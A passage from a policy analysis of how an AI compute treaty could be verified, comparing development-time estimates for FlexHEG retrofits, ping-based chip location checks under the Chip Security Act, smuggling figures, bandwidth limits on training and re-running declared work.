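Scher and Thiergart argue that a retrofit would be faster than new AI chips because secure processors are simpler, so factories could make large numbers of them quickly, and because they can be added to chips that already exist.

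Petrie and Aarne estimate that the retrofit could be deployed within two to four years if integration is straightforward. For hardware built into new chips, they estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years: one to four years to change all the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI. The comparison somewhat favors the retrofit, because the estimate for new chips includes the time they take to spread, while for the retrofit they don't say what share of chips would have the device.

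A retrofit also requires inspectors to find the existing chips and technicians to have physical access to them. Data-centre operators or chip companies have to cooperate, especially if the device replaces a part that affects performance. Petrie and Aarne's preferred candidate is the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Some operators already use their own cards, and switching to a FlexHEG version could be costly.

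Each government must also be confident that nobody has hidden a backdoor in the device. As with new chips, inspectors can compare a sample with the design. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result, so that one compromised processor can't approve a violation. This protection adds time because rivals have to agree on the manufacturers and examine the products before mass production starts.

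### Several estimates in one report

Scher and Thiergart give several figures for FlexHEGs in different parts of their report.

| Part of the report | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Under 2 years | Designing and testing one version, before any retrofitting |
| Discussion of chip location | 1–2 years, plus 1 year | Developing a device that checks location, then mass production and retrofitting |
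| Table of ratings | 2–5 years | FlexHEGs in general, on existing or new chips |
| List of mechanisms to start early | 1–3 years | Lead time for adding a processor and enclosure to existing chips |
| The same list | 2–5 years | Lead time for new, more secure chips |

The first two estimates are compatible. Both allow up to two years for development, and the summary leaves out the year for production and retrofitting. Together they imply a total of two to three years.

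The ratings table's range of two to five years is the same as for new chips. According to the table's notes, a FlexHEG may require new AI chips, depending on the design, so the upper end probably reflects that possibility. Development time may also depend on what the device has to do. One that only checks location has to respond to signals and protect a secret key, whereas one that checks training must also monitor and control what the chip is doing. Security testing may also add time, since testing an enclosure against attacks by a state could take much longer than testing it against a thief.

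If development takes at least a year and production and retrofitting take another year, completing these stages in sequence would take at least two years. The low end of the one-to-three-year estimate therefore makes sense only if the stages overlap almost completely or if "lead time" ends when the first devices are ready.

With strong political will, a planner could reasonably allow two to three years for a retrofit that locates chips, and up to five years for one that also checks training.

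### How long the fitting would take

The year for production and retrofitting can be checked with a simple schedule. Suppose again that there are 2.5 million servers with eight chips each, and that each server needs one device. Development takes 18 months, the middle of Scher and Thiergart's range. Technicians then fit r servers a month. If they can find every server and none goes out of use, the time to reach a share s of the chips is:

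18 months + (s × 2.5 million ÷ r)

| Servers fitted per month | Fitting time for 50% | Fitting time for 95% | Total for 50% | Total for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25 months | 48 months | 3.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 100,000 | 13 months | 24 months | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 200,000 | 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |

Finishing within Scher and Thiergart's year therefore means retrofitting about 200,000 servers a month. If a pair of technicians can retrofit two servers a day and works 250 days a year, this takes almost 10,000 technicians. Hiring them looks possible, since the TSA recruited several times as many airport screeners in its first year, but getting them into a rival's data centres would be harder. If the factory's output rose steadily to full speed over six months, every total would be three months longer.

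The schedule covers only the servers in use today. Servers built during the 18 months of development would also need a retrofit, and if the total number of servers doubled in that time, all the fitting times in the table would double. Manufacturers could reduce the extra work by building new servers with space and connections for the device, even before its design is final.

The assumption that technicians can find every server is also optimistic. Around a million of the world's 20 million chips might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough investigation. Retrofitting 95% of chips would then require fitting every chip that inspectors could find, and the missing million would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

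Once the device is ready, factories can also add it to new servers, so both retrofitting and chip turnover would increase coverage. Suppose technicians fit 100,000 old servers a month while the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The device would then cover half of all computing power after about six months of fitting and 95% after a little over a year and a half. Turnover alone would take nine months to reach half and more than three years to reach 95%. Retrofitting saves more time in the later stage, when the remaining old chips matter most.

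### Funding and prototypes since 2024

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. The aim was to bring every part to at least level 7 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). Level 7 is roughly a full prototype working in realistic conditions.

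Some modest funding followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists grants worth $4.1 million, most of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Two projects at the company Earendil were to receive $1.3 million between them, and Amodo Design was to receive $1.2 million. Smaller grants went to recipients including TamperSec and several universities. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers another $2–10 million, but for hardware-enabled mechanisms of all kinds.

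Petrie and Aarne's time estimates for the enclosure, the processor and the software add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and deploying them. They describe their plan as a $10–100 million effort. These figures support Scher and Thiergart's Medium rating, which allows for up to 200 experts working for a year. But the plan is for a tamper-evident enclosure, and a tamper-proof one that could withstand tampering by a state would take more work.

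If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, $4.1 million pays for about 20 person-years. That is between a fifth and a half of the work in Petrie and Aarne's plan, and a tenth of the maximum effort for a Medium rating. Companies may be doing related work at their own expense, but public funding is far below the level of the crash programme assumed in the 2024 estimates.

The design has also become less demanding. The original version had one AI chip per enclosure and always disabled the chip after tampering. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) allow several chips per enclosure and make disabling them optional. They remain confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. A government given a two-year estimate for FlexHEG should therefore check which version the estimate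 covers.

The prototypes are modest so far. In 2024 engineers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is much easier than controlling its data. A team listed in the directory of Protocol Labs, a technology company, reports that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware, but its entry gives no test results. The memo's forecast therefore seems at best partly right. But it was conditional on a consolidated effort, and a few million dollars spread over several teams hardly counts as one, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the engineers misjudged the difficulty.

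*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026), a paper on monitoring the data that enters and leaves AI clusters, still listed tamper-proof enclosures among "proposed solutions". Companies that want to protect their models from theft may create demand for similar hardware. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) calls for AI chips that stay secure under physical attack. Such demand could pay for some of the research, but a company protecting its own models wants the enclosure to work, whereas under a treaty the owner may try to break it.

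Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. They estimated that a full-scale effort would take two to four years to reach deployment, so one that began in January 2027 would get there between 2029 and 2031.

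## Verifying where chips are: a 2024 estimate set against events since

Checking where a chip is located is much simpler than building a FlexHEG, because software on the chip can answer messages from a server. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated this method, ping-based location, High and estimated that it would take two to four years to develop. Since then, Nvidia has announced software that could indicate which country its chips are in, and the US Congress has come close to requiring a check on whether exported AI chips have been diverted.

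### How a delay check works

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip whose owner may be cheating. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a method of faking GPS signals that cost its developers about $200. Satellite signals also have trouble reaching chips inside a data centre. A chip's internet address is also unreliable, because the owner can route the connection through another country. Brass and Aarne therefore prefer to measure delay.

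A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature with the matching public key and measures how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. They have to go there and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most:

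d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Every extra millisecond, whatever the cause, adds 100 km to the limit.

Response time is strong evidence of a chip's location only when the reply is fast. Brass and Aarne give the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, which includes everywhere on Earth.

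Owners can repeat the test, and only the fastest answer matters. If congestion made half of all attempts too slow, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand. Repetition doesn't help if the normal route to a landmark is too long, so the landmarks have to be in the right places.

A landmark can rule out a location if the chip's answer arrives sooner than it could from there. Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul can rule it out if the answer takes less than 6 milliseconds. The Russian city of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdańsk would need the answer in less than 1 millisecond. Brass and Aarne think several landmarks per region would probably be enough for regions far from China and Russia, such as Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia and Eastern Europe, a landmark might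 cover only one large city and its surroundings.

A cheat might also use a faster link than fibre, such as radio. A cautious verifier can allow for this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no link can exceed. To prove that it is within 1,000 km, a chip must then answer in under 6.7 milliseconds instead of 10. But Brass and Aarne's trials with real network delays suggest that chips whose owners report their location truthfully might fail such a test more than half the time.

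### Why the private key has to stay secret

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to China and leaves a small computer at the original address to relay messages. As long as the private key is still inside the chip, every challenge has to travel to China and back. The detour delays the answer, so the relay can't make the chip seem closer than it is.

The smuggler could reduce the delay by leasing dark fibre (spare cable) for private use. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Such a line could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that sets a time limit based on the speed of light in fibre.

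Once someone has extracted the key, this timing doesn't help, because the small computer can sign the challenge itself and answer within a millisecond, wherever the chip is.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 paper, addresses this weakness by proposing to identify each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. An attacker would then have no key to steal, although a state might still try to imitate those characteristics.

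### Two estimates with different adversaries

Brass and Aarne's main finding is that software-only delay checks seem feasible "in the near future". They estimate that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two papers have different aims, which may be why this sounds far easier than two to four years of development.

| | Brass and Aarne | Scher and Thiergart |
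|---|---|---|
| Main use | Enforcing export controls | Verifying a treaty |
| What the check has to show | The chip is outside restricted countries | The chip is where its owner declared it |
| Main adversary | Smugglers who want to avoid being caught | A state that has the chips in its own buildings |
| Protection for the key | Mostly what chips already have | Probably better chip security |
| Estimate | Near future, under $1 million | High, 2–4 years |

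Brass and Aarne expect motivated and sophisticated adversaries to get round their cheap version, and they don't claim it would stop a state. They compare it to a spam filter, which is useful because it catches most of the careless attempts. For treaty verification they call for "provably secure" software or hardware, which would take much more work.

The need to protect the key could explain most of the difference in time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure chip identities would take one to three years. Adding a year for the software and servers gives two to four years, the same as their range for ping-based location, though the match may be a coincidence.

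Extracting keys from chips would be harder for a smuggler than for a state. If a laboratory could do it for $5,000 per chip, a smuggler would have to find one willing to do the work and add about a fifth to the price of each H100. A state could extract the keys from 100,000 chips for $500 million, well within the billions that Scher and Thiergart assume it would spend.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

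Most of the recent work on location checks is a response to smuggling. CNAS (2023) predicted that people linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives a later estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. That averages over 225,000 a year, more than twice the forecast even if "tens of thousands" is taken to mean almost 100,000.

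Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 measures computing power rather than the number of chips, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI based the figure on two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other from evidence of their resale in China. Every successfully smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so each estimate is a check on the other.

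The uncertainty is large because researchers see only the schemes that somebody has uncovered. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten. For a given number of detected chips, the total trade would be five times as large if 90% of it were hidden rather than 50%.

Smugglers also use several routes, some to countries other than China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and an importer that brought in $4.6 billion worth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 AI chips that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

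Even the lower total matters for a treaty. If all 450,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, they could fill four clusters of 100,000, each capable of about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

### What companies have built since 2024

In December 2025, 13 months after Scher and Thiergart published their estimate, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

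A monitoring tool for customers is not yet a verification mechanism. If customers can choose whether to run it, a smuggler can leave it off. An outside verifier would also need to know that the answers came unaltered from the right chips.

Other developers have worked on delay checks directly. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) writes that such checks "have been demoed using Nvidia H100s". In *The Chip Security Act* (ASF and GeoComply, 2026), GeoComply, which sells location checks, argues that existing technology can be adapted to chip exports. Both documents support legislation, and GeoComply could profit from it. Demonstrating the checks on a few machines whose owners cooperate is also much easier than running them on millions of chips, some of them held by smugglers.

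American regulators had already shown interest in verifying chip location. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an export authorisation that required applicants to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the intended country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, named delay checks as one possible method.

These developments support the High rating and fit Brass and Aarne's expectation that a software version was close. Chip companies made this progress without a crash programme or a legal requirement.

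### The Chip Security Act and its deadlines

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows twice as long.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
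|---|---|---|
| A basic security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Rules for reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

Rehman assumes that pressure from industry lengthened the deadlines. But the main change was already in a July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), where "180 days" is struck out and replaced with "one year". The industry's main trade group first publicly called the mandates potentially infeasible eight months later, although companies may have lobbied in private before then.

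The requirement also became less specific. The July 2025 draft still required mechanisms that "implement location verification". The March 2026 version requires "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and U.S. House of Representatives (2026) used the same phrase in a June amendment with the same one-year deadline. Under the March definition, periodic inspections count as a security mechanism. Commerce decides which methods to accept, so the Act could take full effect without any chip responding to a ping.

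Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, which could give owners time to move chips before a visit. The text also allows, but doesn't require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Such a record would help inspectors under a later treaty, because the chips' owners wouldn't have written it.

By 9 December 2026 the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support had grown after senators questioned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of chips to China. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign to remove a different export measure from the defence bill. The Act, however, looks likely to pass, since Congress has passed a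 defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with a one-year deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the basic requirement. That would be 31 months after the bill was introduced, including 19 months in Congress. Nvidia announced its tool only seven months after the bill was introduced, so legislation is taking longer than engineering, at least for the weaker form of this mechanism.

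The stronger mechanisms could take until about December 2030 if Commerce used all the time the March version allows. That is four years, the top of Scher and Thiergart's range, but the two figures measure different things. A legal deadline is the latest date for a government decision, and the Act lets the Secretary decide how strong the mechanisms should be.

### Can the industry comply?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this".

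Foster's account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the bill. According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Still, it is believable that a company with a tool for monitoring chips across data centres could also make those chips respond to a ping.

The association has an interest too, because its members sell the chips. But "untested" is fair if it refers to a compulsory system covering many companies' products and thousands of customers' networks. Nvidia may be able to add the feature to its own chips even if other companies would find it harder. "Potentially infeasible" is a less convincing criticism of the March text, which limits the basic requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law and allows inspections instead.

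Some critics worry more about security than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

The comparison is weak for a simple delay check, which needs no access to the data on a chip. It is stronger for a feature that can disable a chip remotely, because an attacker who gained control of the feature could shut down someone else's data centre. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. That bill would raise this problem much more directly than the current Act does.

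R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) adds that putting the Act into the defence bill has hindered debate about it. This also makes feasibility harder to judge, since public hearings would have been a good place to ask engineers what they could deliver and by when.

Another objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A delay check would give the same result in both cases. It can detect smuggled chips but not a forbidden customer who rents chips in a permitted country.

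### CSET's assessment of costs and benefits

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It compares five kinds of location check: in-person inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips that owners send in by post, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. It assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

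Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, including mailing chips to inspectors, which resembles Avellar and Grunewald's idea of sending randomly chosen chips to an embassy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This fits the earlier estimates. Grunewald estimated that inspecting a million chips would cost $2.5 million a year, which is more than Brass and Aarne expect a whole ping system to cost over several years.

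The number of scenarios makes the result look more certain than it is. A simulation covers only the range of assumptions its designers choose, and nobody yet has data on how well smugglers would evade a large ping system. The result does show that the ranking of the two methods depends little on the exact values within that range.

The more cost-effective method may also find fewer chips overall. If pings cost $1 million and found 1,000 diverted chips, while inspections cost $10 million and found 5,000, pings would be twice as cost-effective but find 4,000 fewer chips. This is one reason a government might want both. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations" and that inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

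False alarms could be one such limitation. A smuggled chip will probably stay offline, so the verifier has to treat a missing response as a warning sign. But chips in the right country can also fail to respond in time. If 10,000 of a million exported chips were in the wrong country and never responded, and 5% of the other 990,000 also failed the test, BIS would receive 59,500 warnings, of which only about one in six would be real. If only 0.5% of the chips in the right country failed, about two in three warnings would be real.

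This difference would matter to BIS, which does only about 1,500 end-use checks a year. But a single visit could resolve thousands of warnings from the same data centre, and the March version of the Act gives owners a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before they have to report it.

Pings also don't stop a smuggled chip from working. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that without location checks, the government must choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips and looser export rules that smugglers can exploit.

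### Why a treaty needs more than an export law

None of these events shows whether Scher and Thiergart were right that making the checks secure against a state would take two to four years. Their estimate counts from when a government makes this a priority, and none has yet, so the lack of a state-proof version after two years doesn't show that the estimate was too short. Nvidia's tool doesn't show that it was too long, because the tool doesn't have to withstand a state.

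A fair test would need an independent team with a well-equipped laboratory, a supply of current chips and permission to publish how much it cost to extract a key. If the cost were very high, existing chips might be good enough, and the development time could fall below two years. If extracting a key cost a few hundred dollars, verifiers would need new chips, add-on devices or a method that doesn't rely on keys.

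The landmark servers would be another difficulty. A server can only show that a chip is within some radius, which can't be smaller than the actual distance between them. Locating chips deep inside a large country therefore requires servers in that country, where the government could seize or tamper with them. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent location by about 700 km. An export-control system can mostly avoid this risk by keeping its landmarks in friendly countries.

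A treaty also needs more precision. With excellent landmark coverage, the best delay methods have a typical error of just under 10 km. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in its declared data centre or a secret one across town. Checking that would still require cameras and inspectors.

The Act can't secure a rival's consent either. It covers chips exported from the United States or moved within and between foreign countries, so it gives China no information about chips in American data centres. It also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China condemned the plan to add the Act and two other export measures to the defence bill.

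That reaction was to a package meant to keep advanced chips out of China, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to checks that applied equally to both sides. But the technology's association with export controls could make it harder to use in a treaty. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to distrust a location feature that an American company had built under an American law to enforce restrictions on China. They would probably want to examine the design or help write a new one, and the development time would then depend partly on China.

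## Checking what chips are used for: bandwidth limits and re-running declared work

A chip that stays in its declared data centre can still take part in a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart rate two ways to rule this out with existing chips, though both estimates are fragile. Limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange (rated High, 1–2 years to develop) uses familiar equipment, but the limits may stop working as training methods change. Re-running samples of declared work (Medium, 1–5 years) should stay useful for longer, but it needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets.

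### Why training needs faster links than text generation

A large training run usually spreads its data over many groups of chips, each with a full copy of the model. Each group processes different examples and calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to each of the model's weights. The groups then average their gradients, update their copies and start the next step. At every step, each group has to send and receive a set of numbers as large as the model.

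Groups of chips that answer users' questions need to exchange almost no data with each other, because each group can handle separate requests and only text has to pass in or out. Low bandwidth between groups would therefore barely affect text generation but would severely slow ordinary training.

Scher and Thiergart work out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta did most of the training with groups of 128 H100s. A gradient takes up 2 bytes, so a full set takes up about 810 GB, and each step lasted about 6.2 seconds. The traffic in each direction is then:

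810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 of them, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Scaling up Meta's figures for 16 chips, a group of 128 can read about 40,000 tokens a second:

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes/s, or 85 KB/s

By this estimate, ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text.

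Most of that gap disappears with low-communication training, in which each group trains alone for many steps before combining its results with the others. Scher and Thiergart allow for groups that share results 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time. That leaves 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, which is still about 150 times the bandwidth needed for text. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), just above what text needs.

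| Traffic for a group of 128 chips, in each direction | Per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB |
| Suggested limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 KB |
| Reading text | 85 KB |
| Writing text | 17 KB |

Under this limit, each exchange of results in low-communication training would take about 18 hours instead of ten minutes. Training would be about 105 times slower, so a three-month run would take 26 years. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that a model whose layers are divided among 128 groups would train about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama did, even with heavy compression.

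All these numbers are illustrative. The figure for reading text comes from a much smaller group of chips, and other models would need different limits.

### Limits in the network and limits in the chip

The quicker way to impose a limit is to put special equipment on the links between groups. Scher and Thiergart imagine a physical switch with a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors and cameras could monitor it without revealing the operator's code, model or data. The fast setting is necessary because loading Llama at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days. They suggest allowing it occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Each group may also need shielding against hidden radio links.

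The world's roughly 20 million AI chips would form about 156,000 groups of 128. If engineers spent a year designing the equipment, technicians would have to convert 13,000 groups a month to install it within another year. The FlexHEG schedule required 200,000 servers a month, but a group could take longer to convert than a server, because it means rewiring 16 servers of eight chips each. One to two years is plausible for the engineering, but tight if the limits have to cover every chip.

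Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips with fast connections only to a fixed set of others. Scher and Thiergart rate this Medium, at 3–5 years, because owners would have to replace their chips. They cite an industry expert, interviewed for the CNAS report, who thought the necessary interoperability could be at least two years away. Even then, coverage would depend on how quickly owners replaced their existing chips.

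Bandwidth limits built into chips would be harder to remove than limits set in network equipment. A government that left a treaty could switch its network equipment back to full speed almost at once, but it would need new chips to escape a built-in limit. However, a network limit is easier to correct if it turns out to be wrong. A limit built into a chip designed in 2027 might still be in force in 2032, even if training methods had changed by then.

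### How the rating could expire

The suggested bandwidth limit has almost no margin. Scher and Thiergart want a forbidden run to take about 100 times longer, and their limit makes it 105 times longer. If new methods reduced the necessary communication tenfold, the three-month run would take 2.6 years instead of 26. With a hundredfold reduction, the limit would hardly slow it.

Their allowance for low-communication training is also rough. It multiplies the savings from two separate experiments, one of which involved adjusting an existing model (fine-tuning) rather than training one from scratch. They call the result a large source of error.

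Research on low-communication training has continued, much of it building on a 2023 method called DiLoCo. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that later versions have worked for models with up to 10 billion weights and reduced communication by a factor of up to 500. It also cautions that researchers have mostly measured how well these models predict text, and less often how well they perform tasks after fine-tuning.

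*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) describes a method that, with two groups, sent one-fourteenth as much data as DiLoCo and predicted text almost as accurately. With four groups, it sent about an eighth as much, with a greater loss of accuracy. Both methods shared results only every 128 steps, so the two-group version sent about 1,800 times less data than it would have by sharing at every step without the smaller messages. The paper's traffic total for ordinary training implies a saving nearer 30,000-fold, but the sharing interval and the smaller messages don't explain most of the difference. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold saving, which is well above the lower figure but below the higher one.

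*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the time that groups spend waiting for each other and performs about as well as DiLoCo. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that longer gaps between exchanges still make the model worse, because the copies drift apart. That trade-off may slow further progress. It is also uncertain how far these savings carry over to the largest models, since Llama 3.1 405B is 40 times the size of a model with 10 billion weights.

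A verifier could respond by tightening the limit. Seventeen bits per token is generous, and Scher and Thiergart think compression could bring it below one bit. Text would then need only about 5 KB/s, so the verifier could lower the limit about 17-fold and still leave enough bandwidth for text. They expect training to continue to need more bandwidth than text, though the right limit may have to change over time.

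Growing use of generated data is a harder problem. Developers can have one model produce text and then train another on it. Producing the text is inference, which the limits are meant to allow. Let g be the share of a run's computation spent on generating data, and suppose the limit makes the rest 100 times slower. The whole run then takes this many times as long as it would without a limit:

g + 100 × (1 − g)

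The bandwidth limit makes a run with no generated data 100 times slower. If generating data takes up half of the computation, the run is about 50 times slower, and at 90% it is 11 times slower. At 99%, the run takes only twice as long, which a determined state could easily accept.

Scher and Thiergart raise this as a future possibility. The share probably varies between developers. A treaty could count generating data towards the training limit, but inspectors would then need to know what text the chips were producing and why. The main advantage of bandwidth limits is that inspectors don't need this information.

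None of this makes the equipment harder to build, so in ten years the mechanism could still deserve a High rating and a development estimate of 1–2 years but be useless against a forbidden run. Governments should therefore repeat the calculation with current training methods before ordering the equipment, and at regular intervals after installing it.

### How re-running works

Re-running depends less on how training is done, because the operator has to explain whatever its chips have computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with four main steps:

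1. From time to time, each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It logs a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would be different if the snapshot changed.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model at various stages.
3. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the operator has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it.
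4. The two sides jointly repeat short stretches of the training and check that they lead to the snapshot.

A snapshot that matches no transcript is a sign of undeclared work. If a run used 1% of the operator's chips, inspecting 299 chips gives a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part, by the same sampling formula used for missing chips.

A matching result isn't enough on its own, because an operator might invent a transcript that happens to lead to the right weights. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to establish both that the declared work gives the claimed result and that nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the work. Compute accounting helps with the second requirement, because if the accounts show that the operator had no spare chip time, a forger can use only as much compute as the declared job would have taken. Confirming the accounts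 requires re-running declared work, so the two methods support each other.

Scher and Thiergart rate most of these parts separately:

| Part | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping training transcripts | High, under 1 year | The transcripts are highly confidential |
| Proving that a run started from random weights | High, under 1 year | The verifier must be able to reproduce the starting point |
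| Saving snapshots on the chip | Medium, 1–5 years | Current chips may not be secure enough |
| Proving that a transcript is the only plausible one | Medium, 1–3 years | Certainty may be impossible |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Medium, 1–6 years | Neither side trusts the other's hardware |

Proof of a random start matters because a large run could otherwise appear in the records as several small ones.

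Shavit presents the system as a set of open problems, and warns that many older chips lack the necessary security features and may be impossible to retrofit.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design that gathers evidence from a data centre's external links instead of its chips. A device on every link would hash all the data that passes and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to put the original data through a re-running facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Glass splitters in the fibre would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the two sides wouldn't need a processor they both trust.

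They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but nobody has yet tested the complete hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gb/s, over 2,500 times more. They note that engineers have built related devices that work at full speed. The design matters mainly for the 1–5 year estimate for snapshots, because it is a substitute that might be ready sooner. It also fits Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 1–2 years for sensors that measure properties such as network traffic.

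### Can a verifier get the same answer twice?

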